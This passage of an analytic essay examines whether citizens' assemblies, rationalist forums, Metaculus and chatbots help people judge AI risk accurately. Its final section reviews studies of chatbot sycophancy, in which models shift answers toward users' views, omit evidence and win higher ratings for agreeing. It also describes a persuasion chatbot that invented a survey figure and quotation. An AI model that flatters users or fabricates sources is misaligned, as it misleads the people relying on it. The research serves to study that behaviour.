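But EPFL, the host, had an interest in what the members proposed. One proposal asked for lasting public funding of AI research and named EPFL first among its examples. That may simply reflect trust, since 57% of the questionnaire's respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% who trusted technology companies. Members also rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. However, after four days with courteous hosts, members may have found it hard to notice what the hosts left out,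 so a high neutrality rating can't show that nothing was missing.

The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* summarises a report that asks the UK government to set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI and society. The idea came from a one-day meeting of 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. They were stakeholders, not a random sample, so their recommendation doesn't show that the public wants an assembly. Supporters promise the public a continuing say in decisions about AI, which is different from helping people estimate its risks better.

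### Who pays, who writes the briefing and what gets discussed

Companies have paid for much of the public deliberation on AI. Meta chose the 2023 forum's four countries, all of which have many Meta users. In November 2025, Meta joined Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft in an Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. The forum had 503 participants in the United States and India. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab promised in its announcement, *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, that the forum would improve "product market fit" and help companies build trust and legitimacy with users.

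According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to those uses if people kept control, for example by approving an agent's actions before it completed them. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the company's own summary, adds that participants wanted to know when they were dealing with an AI agent. Neither account gives percentages, so readers can't tell how many participants held these views before or after deliberating.

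Sponsors can also easily read the results as approval. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said that the findings "underscore the importance of our key focus areas". A company can get such a result without tampering with a briefing, just by asking how people would like to use AI agents rather than whether anyone should build them.

The organisers have replies to the charge of bias. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*, Fishkin stresses that participants in the 2023 forum weighed the pros and cons of every proposal and questioned panels of competing experts. For the forum on agents, academics and civil society groups checked the briefing for balance and accuracy. These are real safeguards, and the Harvard event had nothing like them beyond Kestin's questions, but they are not entirely independent. One of the groups that checked the briefing, the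 Collective Intelligence Project, had also advised the companies' project. In the wearables forum, 20% of participants agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions, though more than 90% said it gave everyone a chance to take part.

A balanced briefing also doesn't help people judge subjects it omits. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* lists events on chatbots, on AI agents and on the use of AI to protect the integrity of information in Taiwan. None of their titles mentions catastrophe or loss of control. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll held in October 2025 with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, plus control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such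 as work, health care and housing. These harms deserve public discussion, but the poll doesn't show how people would judge the risk of extinction after hearing both sides. The Colorado group was also small, so a percentage based on its 52 people has a margin of error of about 14 points in either direction.

Perhaps lay people shouldn't be asked to estimate such risks. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are well suited to stating what a society values and how much risk it will accept. They can also set limits on emergency powers in advance, and judge afterwards whether institutions acted properly. But diagnosing a technical incident requires speed, specialised knowledge and sometimes secrecy, so Xiyue would leave that to experts. Xiyue's model is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which began with a target for cutting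 emissions and worked out fair ways to meet it.

This division of labour is sensible, but it works less well when the experts disagree about the facts. Suppose an assembly decides to accept at most a 1% chance of human extinction through AI by 2100 in return for AI's benefits. AI development could continue if the assembly went by the superforecasters' median of 0.38% in the 2022 tournament, but would have to stop or change if it went by the AI specialists' median of 3%. So even after agreeing on how much risk to accept, the members would still have to judge which group of experts to believe.

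To test whether deliberation helps people judge AI risk better, organisers could add short-term forecasts and questions about specialists' views to the surveys that participants and the control group already answer. A standing assembly would especially suit the forecasts, because it would still be meeting when the outcomes were known.

Organisers could also assign people at random to hear different experts, to help separate learning from persuasion. Suppose one group questioned Soares and ended with a median estimate of 70%, while a similar group questioned Mitchell and ended with 5%. The estimates would then depend mainly on which expert each group heard. If both groups ended with similar estimates and could explain the case on each side, they would be much more likely to have learned something about the risk.

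## Do online forums make views of AI risk more accurate or more extreme?

People on an online forum choose whom they discuss AI with and can leave when they stop enjoying it, whereas participants in a deliberative poll talk with whomever the organisers selected. Members of a few such forums took extinction through AI seriously long before most academics did, but there is hardly any direct evidence on whether taking part makes people judge the risk more accurately. Metaculus, a forecasting site, has the record that is easiest to check. Its users' forecasts about AI have been better than guesswork, but worse than their forecasts on other subjects.

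### From a group blog to government

In November 2006, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson became the main writers of Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning. In February 2009, Yudkowsky moved his essays to a new site, LessWrong, where anyone can register and write about reasoning, decisions and AI. The AI Alignment Forum opened in 2018 as a smaller, more selective companion for technical work on making AI systems act as people intend. The EA Forum belongs to the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. The communities overlap. Of effective altruists surveyed in 2014, 31% had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, though by 2020 the share fell to about 8%.

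Their ideas reached a wider public through books such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and through journalists who cited posts from LessWrong. A quarter of the 1,636 LessWrong readers who answered a 2013 survey had found the site through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction.

The ideas spread to companies and government through people and funding. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many prominent researchers say Yudkowsky's writing led them to enter the field. Paul Christiano, a well-known LessWrong user, worked at OpenAI and later headed safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has close ties to effective altruism and has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for transformative AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, which makes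 the article's criticism of this small community more credible.

### What votes and moderators do

On LessWrong and the EA Forum, members vote on posts and comments, and the votes a member receives add up to a score called karma. Votes from members with more karma count for more. On LessWrong, a strong vote from one of the two or three highest-ranked members counts for about 10 points. This weighting is meant to stop a rush of newcomers from deciding what everyone sees when a subject becomes popular.

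People who share a forum's outlook probably find it easier to earn karma, which gives their votes more weight in deciding what others read. *Revisiting the karma system*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that concentrated karma worsens groupthink. Its author estimated having three to six times a beginner's strong voting power after writing fewer than a dozen main posts. Defenders reply that voting power grows roughly with the logarithm of karma, so each extra point of voting power takes much more karma than the last. This limits how far one person can dominate, but it does little to limit the combined influence of a hundred experienced members who think alike.

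The evidence that weighted votes work is mostly the opinion of people who run or use the sites. Someone who helped to build LessWrong's system believes it has helped more than anything else they worked on there. On the EA Forum, weighted votes also save moderators work, because experienced members can push a poor post off the front page. One member asked whether heavily weighted votes had led to better results than lighter ones would have. A forum could test this by giving every member's vote equal weight in a random half of its discussions. Comparing existing posts is less reliable. LessWrong members commenting on *Changing minds vs preaching to the choir* pointed out that long, largely off-topic exchanges could distort any link between a post's karma and its number of comments.

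LessWrong also lets readers vote twice on a comment, once on its quality and once on whether they agree. Only the quality vote affects karma and the order of comments, so readers can reward a good argument even if they reject its conclusion. One supporter of the system observed that the two scores are usually strongly correlated. This may mean that readers still reward agreement, or that they find arguments for their own views better. The same person suggested a search for comments with high karma and high disagreement, which would be an easy way for newcomers to find the best objections.

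Moderators can remove posts, but this sometimes backfires. In 2010, a LessWrong user imagined a future AI that would torture simulations of people who had heard of it and failed to help create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post, partly because he feared it would distress readers. He also banned the topic for five years, which made the idea famous.

The Alignment Forum instead controls who can join. Applicants must gain "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong, and a job in AI alignment is not enough. This probably keeps the technical discussion at a high level, but it also lets members decide what counts as good work, and outsiders may judge differently. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has warned on LessWrong that some claims made there lead established academics to think its users are confident and ignorant.

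### Copying and polarisation

Forum readers can usually see how others have voted before they make up their own minds. In 1992, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how sensible people who watch one another's decisions can all repeat the same mistake, a pattern called an information cascade.

Suppose people decide one after another whether an argument about AI risk is sound. Each has private evidence, which is right two times in three, and can see what earlier people decided but not why. The first person follows her evidence. If the second person's evidence points the same way, he makes the same decision. A third person whose evidence points the other way is now outnumbered two to one, so she reasonably joins them. The fourth person learns nothing from her decision, because she would have made it whatever her evidence was. He and everyone after him are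 therefore in the same position as she was.

The first two people are both wrong one time in nine (1/3 × 1/3) and both right four times in nine (2/3 × 2/3). The rest of the time they disagree, their decisions cancel out, and the third person starts afresh. A cascade will almost certainly form sooner or later, and the chance that it is a wrong one is

(1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5.

The chance of error stays at one in five even if thousands of people join in. If 101 people voted without seeing one another's votes, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

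Forums that encourage long explanations should be less prone to cascades than this model implies, because members can see the reasons behind each other's conclusions. Someone who finds a flaw in the first person's argument can point it out and stop others from copying the conclusion. But few readers can check a technical argument about neural networks, and the rest have to rely on its karma or the author's reputation. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a series of conversations with AI safety researchers, asked them to answer from their own understanding rather than defer to others. This is a good way to draw out people's private evidence, and it suggests that the interviewer didn't assume their answers would otherwise be independent.

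Since the 1960s, social psychologists have found that people who lean the same way tend to lean further after discussing the subject together. This effect, called group polarisation, can happen even when people don't copy one another. They hear new arguments mostly for the side they already favour, and they may also want to look like good members of the group.

Sometimes the group is right to become more extreme. Imagine five people who each thought an AI failure had a 50% chance of happening, until a piece of evidence raised their estimate to 60%. In odds, each went from 1 to 1 to 1.5 to 1. If the five pieces of evidence are independent, pooling them gives odds of

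1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 to 1,

or a probability of 88%. All five should leave the discussion far more worried than they arrived. But if they had all read the same essay, they would have only one piece of evidence between them and should stay at 60%. Many members of LessWrong have read the same founding essays by Yudkowsky, so they should be careful about treating one another's agreement as further evidence.

### Early warning, or a club for the convinced?

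A forum can also be full of worried people without having changed anyone's mind. Suppose 1,000 people read its main arguments and 100 find them convincing. Half of the convinced readers join, along with 2% of the other 900. The forum then has 50 convinced members and 18 unconvinced ones, so about 74% of its members are convinced, compared with 10% of everyone who read the arguments.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the field recruits and keeps its members. They looked at forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and concluded that several overlapping groups have become one "epistemic community", with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They describe an imaginary student who reads *Superintelligence* in a student club, finds the forums, takes a job building language models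 and spends her spare time reading safety papers that other members have posted. Each step is reasonable, but she may never talk at length with a well-informed sceptic.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on this study to warn that the community risks intellectual monoculture because it is close-knit and relies heavily on trust and reputation. It proposes rules requiring researchers to share their materials publicly so that outsiders can check their claims. The summary of the podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* goes further, describing a community sustained by an urgency it keeps reproducing.

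Ahmed and colleagues explain how the community sustains itself, but that doesn't show whether its beliefs are wrong. Climate scientists also recruit students, share jargon and apply to the same funders. When someone posted the paper's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, the few replies discussed how hard it was to read and how to format it, but not whether the criticism was right.

Members have taken other criticism more seriously. One member, replying to a list of the field's mistakes, agreed that the field was too insular but asked how far this could be avoided. Two academics who criticised research on existential risk wrote on the EA Forum that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over their critique, including whether to publish it and whether funders would drop them. Their post received more than 300 comments, and at least one early reply was sympathetic.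 The forum therefore gave their criticism a large audience, but fear of losing funding and friends may keep other critics from writing.

Academic journals and conferences provide little check on the forums' most alarming claims. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that catastrophic risks were almost absent from them. Just under 73% of the papers were about three technical subjects: how models work inside, how to attack them, and how to train them to behave. This work may still help prevent a catastrophe, but the argument that one is likely appears mostly elsewhere. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), another review of peer-reviewed research, leaves out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and acknowledges that a complete picture would need a detailed analysis of what people write there.

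The forums deserve credit for discussing a danger that others neglected. Krueger told Transformer that, until quite recently, most academics considered people worried about extinction through AI "very fringe". By the end of 2024, many of the AI researchers in AI Impacts' survey shared this worry. The AI specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament, many of them probably close to these communities, underestimated AI's progress by less than the superforecasters did.

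But a forum can notice a neglected risk without estimating it well. People who worry about every exotic danger will notice the real ones early, so a fair test would also count their false alarms. The researchers' later concern is only partly independent confirmation, since the forums' books, funders and recruits helped to spread it. My example of 1,000 readers could describe a forum that was right or wrong.

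### What mass forums show

Reddit is open to almost anyone, and an upvote from a newcomer counts as much as one from a veteran. Discussions there and on other large sites are often about more everyday risks than extinction. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) used software to analyse posts in online communities about the psychological risks of AI. People described setting limits on their use, giving up harmful habits and rethinking frightening accounts of AI, often with encouragement from other members. Such groups evidently don't only make people more afraid. But encouragement can turn into sycophancy if members support whatever the last person said.

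Alarming subjects seem to attract attention. *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025) compared keywords with online videos' views, likes and comments, and found that controversial and ethical topics, such as unregulated technology, drew many comments. People may comment on a video because they agree with it, are furious or want to make a joke, so the number of comments is weak evidence of what viewers believe.

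It is also hard to know who is writing. In *Disentangling Threads* (2026), researchers who were asked about using AI to analyse forums doubted that commenters represented the wider public or had relevant expertise. One wanted to know users' age and gender but wasn't sure Reddit had this information. A rise in alarmed posts could therefore mean that members had become more worried, or that worried people had joined. To tell which, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, including those who left the forum.

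### Metaculus keeps score

Metaculus asks its users for probabilities and dates, combines the answers and scores them once the outcome is known. A user who exaggerates to impress others will usually lose points. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* (Metaculus, 2023) is the platform's review of its own forecasts. On 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, the community's combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.207 (lower is better), compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. A version that gives more weight to users with good records scored 0.182.

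Critics had called the community's forecasts "near chance". Metaculus replied that even perfectly calibrated forecasters score poorly on questions that are hard to predict. In its simulations, a perfectly calibrated community scored worse than the actual community's 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The record is compatible with good calibration, but 64 questions are too few to establish it. A reader asked for the data, pointing out that Metaculus had an interest in the result. Staff directed the reader to the company's public data service and offered to share the code.

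The community did worse when the outcome was further away. Its forecasts made a year before the outcome scored 0.254 on 13 AI questions, slightly worse than always saying 50%, and 0.145 on 334 questions about all subjects. The weighted forecast scored 0.107 on the same 13 questions, so some users apparently knew much more than the typical user, though 13 questions are too few to establish this reliably.

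Metaculus also did better than chance on questions that ask for a number or a date. But Open Philanthropy found in 2023 that the average score on such questions about AI was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all subjects, on a scale where higher is better. According to *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, forecasters had been too confident, and events had surprised them in both directions. This is some evidence that the forum does not consistently exaggerate AI's progress.

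Metaculus's best-known forecasts are about when general AI will arrive. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) covers a modest version, and another question has a stricter standard. The table shows how the median dates changed in a year.

| Question | Late October 2025 | 26 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First weakly general AI | 17 October 2027 | 3 September 2027 |
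| First general AI | June 2033 | 8 November 2030 |

The date for weakly general AI moved by only six weeks, while the date for general AI came forward by more than two and a half years. But FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that the Metaculus community and several well-known forecasters moved their dates later between 2025 and 2026, and that everyone in its comparison who updated between January and April 2026 then chose an earlier date. They may all have responded sensibly to the same new AI systems, or partly to one another. Users can see the community's median, so the 1,900 forecasters' estimates are not independent.

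The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median forecast of January 2026 for weakly general AI, about 25 years earlier than the community had expected in early 2020. January 2026 passed with the question still open. A median date leaves about an even chance that the event comes later, so one miss is little evidence of poor forecasting, but a reader who took the headline as a promise would have been misled.

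Even on Metaculus, popularity is not always a guide to accuracy. In October 2025, users could vote on what might affect the date for weakly general AI. A joke suggestion that an AI would enrol at an arts university in Vienna had 22 votes, and nobody lost points for voting for it. Published tests showing that AI agents could reliably complete more than 50 steps had one vote, and delays in connecting data centres to the power grid had none.

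Scoring forecasts doesn't make them more accurate when the question is human extinction. In October 2026, 168 forecasters on Metaculus gave a combined 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after the arrival of general AI. That is much lower than the median of 10% in AI Impacts' survey, though the survey's question was broader and set no five-year limit. Metaculus's scoring also rewards a low answer, since nobody will be left to collect points if humans die out.

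## Can a chatbot explain AI risk without flattering the person who asks?

A chatbot answers one person at a time, so its account of AI risk can depend on the beliefs that person has just expressed. Chatbots differ in how much they change their answers to suit the user, from hardly at all to a great deal. People also tend to give higher ratings to chatbots that agree with them, which makes the problem harder to fix. A brief search of the literature found no test of whether chatbots adjust what they say about AI risk, so most of the evidence comes from other subjects.

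### How approval turns into agreement

Developers usually train chatbots partly on human judgements. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

Training a chatbot on people's preferences can make it sycophantic even if nobody wants that. Suppose that when two answers are equally accurate, people pick the one that agrees with the user 55 times in 100. A reward model trained on these choices will learn to score agreement slightly higher. Since training favours whichever answer scores higher, the chatbot may end up agreeing far more than 55% of the time.

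Earlier research cited in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found that people sometimes prefer answers that agree with the user, even when those answers are no more truthful. People's ratings may not be the only cause of sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) suggests that a chatbot may treat a request for help with an idea as a request to support it. Language models also learn to continue a text plausibly, and an example that fits the user's opinion is often a plausible continuation. Changing how people rate answers might therefore reduce sycophancy without removing it.

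### How far do answers follow the user?

The most detailed recent measurements come from *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026). The researchers chose 349 claims on subjects such as health, history and politics, and had AI models write about 32 messages on each. Some messages implied that the user believed the claim, some that the user doubted it, and some that the user had no opinion. The researchers sent the messages to 18 chatbots. Other AI models then estimated how strongly each message and each answer supported the claim, as a probability between 0 and 1.

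The Pander Score measures how far a chatbot's answer moves when the user's apparent belief moves. Both are in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and for each claim the researchers fit the line

log-odds of the answer = a + b × log-odds of the user's message.

The score is the average of b over all the claims, multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means the user's opinion makes no difference. Suppose a chatbot would rate a claim at 50% for a neutral user, while a doubter rates it at 20% and a believer at 80%. With a score of 28, the chatbot would tell the doubter about 40% and the believer about 60%. With a score of 70, it would tell them 27% and 73%.

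The table shows results from August 2026 for six leading models. The first column of scores covers messages that mostly ask a question, and the second covers messages that set a task, such as writing a report.

| Model | Developer | Questions | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google DeepMind | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7 | 18 |
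| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 1 | 19 |

All 18 models deferred to users more when the user set a task. Botas and colleagues counted only tasks where accuracy mattered, so a chatbot would not be marked down for writing talking points for a school debate. In one test, a user asked for a sign with an exaggerated health claim. Grok 4.6 repeated the exaggerated number, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign with a corrected one. The same difference would matter to a teacher who told a chatbot to write a handout saying that experts agree AI is harmless.

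The ranking of the models is more reliable than the exact scores. Two AI models wrote the messages, and on questions, every chatbot scored 8 to 22 points higher with one writer's messages than with the other's. Claude Fable 5's score of 1 may therefore combine a slightly positive result with a slightly negative one. A chatbot that never changed its position, even when the user supplied good evidence, would also score well, and the test can't detect this because Botas and colleagues tried to keep new evidence out of the messages.

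They also measured only the first answer, whereas people may talk to a chatbot for hours. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. Some of that shift may have been a reasonable response to arguments, but a chatbot that resists the user's opinion in its first answer may agree with it by the tenth.

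A chatbot can also defer to a user by being vague. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares seven models' independent judgements of people's posts with the replies they gave when addressing the user. The replies were more often agreeable or non-committal than the judgements. A chatbot that would give a neutral user a probability and reasons might therefore tell a user who calls AI extinction a fantasy that there are many views on the subject.

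### How true examples can mislead

Suppose a man is 60% sure that AI risk is exaggerated, and a chatbot gives him three points in support: companies profit from hype, some past predictions were wrong, and today's models still make silly mistakes. He considers each point twice as likely to come up if he is right as if he is wrong. His 60% is the same as odds of 1.5 to 1, so his new odds are

1.5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 12 to 1,

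which is a probability of 12/13, or about 92%.

His arithmetic is right, but he has overlooked that the chatbot was looking for points that fitted his opinion, and would have found three whether he was right or wrong. Merely hearing three points should have left him at 60%. A neighbour who was 60% sure that the risk was understated could use the same chatbot and end up 92% sure of that.

Batista and Griffiths prove a more general result. In their model, a user who is considering several hypotheses tells a chatbot one of them, choosing each with a probability equal to his belief in it. An unbiased chatbot ignores what he said and draws its examples from the world. If one of his hypotheses is true, he will eventually find it. A sycophantic chatbot draws its examples as though the hypothesis he named were true. After he updates his beliefs, the average over all the ways the conversation could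 have gone is

average of p(h | old and new examples) = p(h | old examples),

where h is any hypothesis. On average, users have learned nothing, even though each of them has responded to the examples by the rules of probability.

Individual users can still become much more certain. Imagine 100 people who are all 60% sure that AI risk is exaggerated. Sixty of them tell the chatbot that it is exaggerated and 40 that it isn't, and each sticks to that statement through a long conversation. By the end, each person is nearly certain of what they told the chatbot. The group's average belief is still 60%, but its average Brier score has worsened from 0.16 to 0.40 if the risk is exaggerated, and from 0.36 to 0.60 if it isn't.

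Real users can judge arguments by their quality as well as their number. If the three best points a chatbot can find for someone's view are weak, that is some evidence against the view. But a non-specialist often can't tell a weak point about AI from a strong one, and has to rely on how many points there are and how confident they sound.

Batista and Griffiths tested their model on 557 people with a number puzzle. Each participant saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants stated their best guess and how sure they were of it, and then a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence. Most versions of the chatbot differed in how they chose the sequence. If someone guessed "increases by 2", the confirming version might show 8-10-12 and the disconfirming version 2-8-14. Another version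 used even numbers from a random list. The default version had no instructions on how to choose, and neither did an "agreeable" version that praised the participant's thinking.

| Version of the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Agreeable | 11.8% | Not reported |
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 |
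| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the default chatbot found the rule a fifth as often as those who saw random sequences, yet became more confident. The default chatbot misled them by showing mostly sequences that fitted their guess, though it told them nothing false, since its sequences also fitted the rule. Praise doesn't seem to have been the main problem, because people did at least as well with the agreeable version as with the default one. Many people in the random group never found the rule, but most of them evidently realised that their first guess was wrong.

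Some of the other comparisons are weaker. The difference in discovery between the confirming and disconfirming versions could be due to chance, although the difference in confidence could not. More people dropped out of the random group, which may have made its results look somewhat better than they were. The larger uncertainty is how far the results of a five-minute puzzle apply to beliefs people care about. Batista and Griffiths point out that strong opinions may be harder to shift, but also that the effect could be stronger on sensitive subjects, because developers train chatbots especially hard to avoid giving offence on them.

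### People prefer the chatbot that agrees

According to Batista and Griffiths, Steve Rathje and colleagues found in 2025 that brief political conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic afterwards. They considered the sycophantic answers better and were more willing to use the chatbot again.

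Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found the same preference when people asked for personal advice. They first gave 11 AI models posts from a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault. The community had blamed the writer of every post, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average.

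In a later experiment, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own life with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. Every participant discussed their conflict with a chatbot, so part of the difference may come from the non-sycophantic chatbot making people doubt themselves. But a developer who chose between the two based on user ratings would still pick the sycophantic one.

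Naveed and Fain compared ratings with accuracy more directly. They told one version of GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy first, another to be gently supportive, and a third to agree with the user even if that meant getting the facts wrong. A fourth version had no special instructions. The share of correct answers varied widely between versions on a test in which a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a wrong answer.

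| Version | Correct after pressure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Gently supportive | 44.7% |
| Strongly agreeable | 8.7% |

All four scored between 53% and 54% on ordinary knowledge questions asked without pressure. The instructions had changed how easily the chatbot gave in, but not its accuracy on these questions.

The researchers then had 200 Americans talk with one of the four versions about content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. People gave the accuracy-first version an average of 3.66 out of 5 for respect, and the strongly agreeable one 4.47. They were also less satisfied with the accuracy-first version than with any of the others, and trusted it less than the version without special instructions. This default version scored about as well as the two sycophantic ones, so making an already agreeable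 chatbot more agreeable didn't improve its ratings.

We can't conclude that people like wrong answers. Participants took no part in the accuracy test, and the instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as how readily it agreed. Participants might have given good ratings to a warmer chatbot that still disagreed with them. As in Gentzkow and Shapiro's account of the news, people who can't check an answer may also trust it more because it fits what they already believe.

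The effects on people's opinions were smaller than those on their ratings. Participants changed their answers in about 37% of discussions, with no clear difference between versions. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first chatbot and 3.6% of those with the chatbot given no special instructions, but the evidence for an overall difference between the four versions was borderline. With about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a modest effect like the one Rathje and colleagues reported.

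### What chatbots say about AI risk

Measuring sycophancy about AI risk naturally starts with how a chatbot answers someone who expresses no opinion. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered a survey question on the subject. More expensive models tended to give higher estimates, and almost all the models named loss of control as the most likely cause. Letting a model reason for longer barely changed its estimate.

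The 241 answers are not independent opinions. The models may well have learned to repeat figures from their training text, such as the medians of 5% and 10% in AI Impacts' published surveys of researchers. The question also didn't mention the user's own view, so the results can't show whether a chatbot would give a frightened user 20% and a sceptic 2%.

Researchers could test whether a chatbot flatters people who ask about AI risk by adding claims on the subject to the Pander Score. They would also need to compare the reasons in each answer, because a chatbot could give everyone the same 10% probability while telling the sceptic only about failed predictions and the frightened user only about escaped agents. Li and colleagues' definition of sycophancy includes leaving out evidence to suit the user, even if the probability stays the same.

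MikhailSamin (2025), in *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, and "pilling" is slang for converting), describes a chatbot built to persuade people that AI is likely to kill everyone. Users type in their counterarguments, and the chatbot replies and asks how helpful the reply was, on a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". When Samin announced it on the EA Forum, it had 24 ratings, with a median of 5 out of 10 and an average of 4.46.

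These ratings are hard to interpret even as a measure of persuasion. One person who gave a zero explained that they were already convinced. Some AI safety researchers gave positive ratings, though they presumably already believed the conclusion. Samin mentions both problems and also worries that people who leave a rating may differ from those who don't.

Better ratings still couldn't show whether users' beliefs had become more accurate. Someone whose estimate of the chance of extinction rose from 1% to 90% might say that the chatbot had completely changed her mind, and so might someone whose estimate rose from 1% to 5%. Ratings also don't show whether the chatbot's claims were true. A forum member called titotal reported that it had cited a survey figure of 69% and a quotation, neither of which appeared in the paper it named, and that its links led nowhere. Samin replied that the chatbot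 did invent details when users asked for numbers, but that it had also said clearly that most researchers don't consider doom more likely than not. He added that most conversations were about arguments rather than surveys.

Another member asked whether the same method could persuade people that vaccines are dangerous. Samin answered that the method depends on being right, because the chatbot makes valid arguments. But he also said he was keeping its instructions private, partly because someone could alter them to make it argue for anything. That suggests the chatbot's persuasiveness doesn't depend entirely on whether its conclusion is true.

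Samin's chatbot is one-sided rather than sycophantic, because it argues for the same conclusion whatever the user believes. It could help someone who underestimates the risk, but it would give someone who already overestimates the risk more reasons to do so.

One-sided chatbots may also be very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford compared AI with human experts across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, even when the experts chose their own issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. It was also more than three times as effective as canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

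The AI seems to have had an advantage because it supplied more information, faster. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. A reader who receives a dozen facts in a few seconds has little chance to check them or ask which facts are missing. If she treats each as separate evidence, as the man in the earlier example did, a long answer could make her very confident whether or not its conclusion was true.

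### Is a deliberative poll a good yardstick?

A chatbot that couldn't influence people couldn't correct their mistakes either, so researchers need a way to tell good influence from bad. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose comparing a chatbot's influence with that of a deliberative poll, where people read balanced briefings, talk to one another and question experts. Two of the three also worked on the Pander Score.

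The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, on subjects including taxes, climate, voting and how chatbots should behave. They then randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of 12 topics and one of six chatbots. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the chatbot, while the rest formed a control group and talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in rating after a chatbot conversation with the average change in the original poll.

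Support for a proposal tended to move in the same direction after chatbot conversations as it did in the polls. The link was statistically significant both for the questions about chatbots and for those about other policies. It didn't appear in the control group, so using a chatbot can't by itself explain it. The six chatbots had similar effects on opinion, although people liked some much more than others and gave GPT-5 relatively low ratings. This is another sign that ratings are a poor guide to a chatbot's effect on people's views.

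In the polls, people's views moved closer together, and so did the average views of Democrats and Republicans. After the chatbot conversations, however, the spread of views was slightly wider and the gap between the parties hardly changed. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might be the reason, because a chatbot may be more likely than a fellow citizen with the opposite opinion to tell people what they want to hear. They haven't tested this, and the difference in spread between the people who discussed their topic and the control group was not statistically significant.

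This spread matters more for detecting sycophancy than the average, which is the benchmark's main measure. In Batista and Griffiths's model, a sycophantic chatbot leaves the average belief unchanged but moves individuals' beliefs further apart. A chatbot could therefore match a poll's average changes fairly well while confirming many users in what they already thought.

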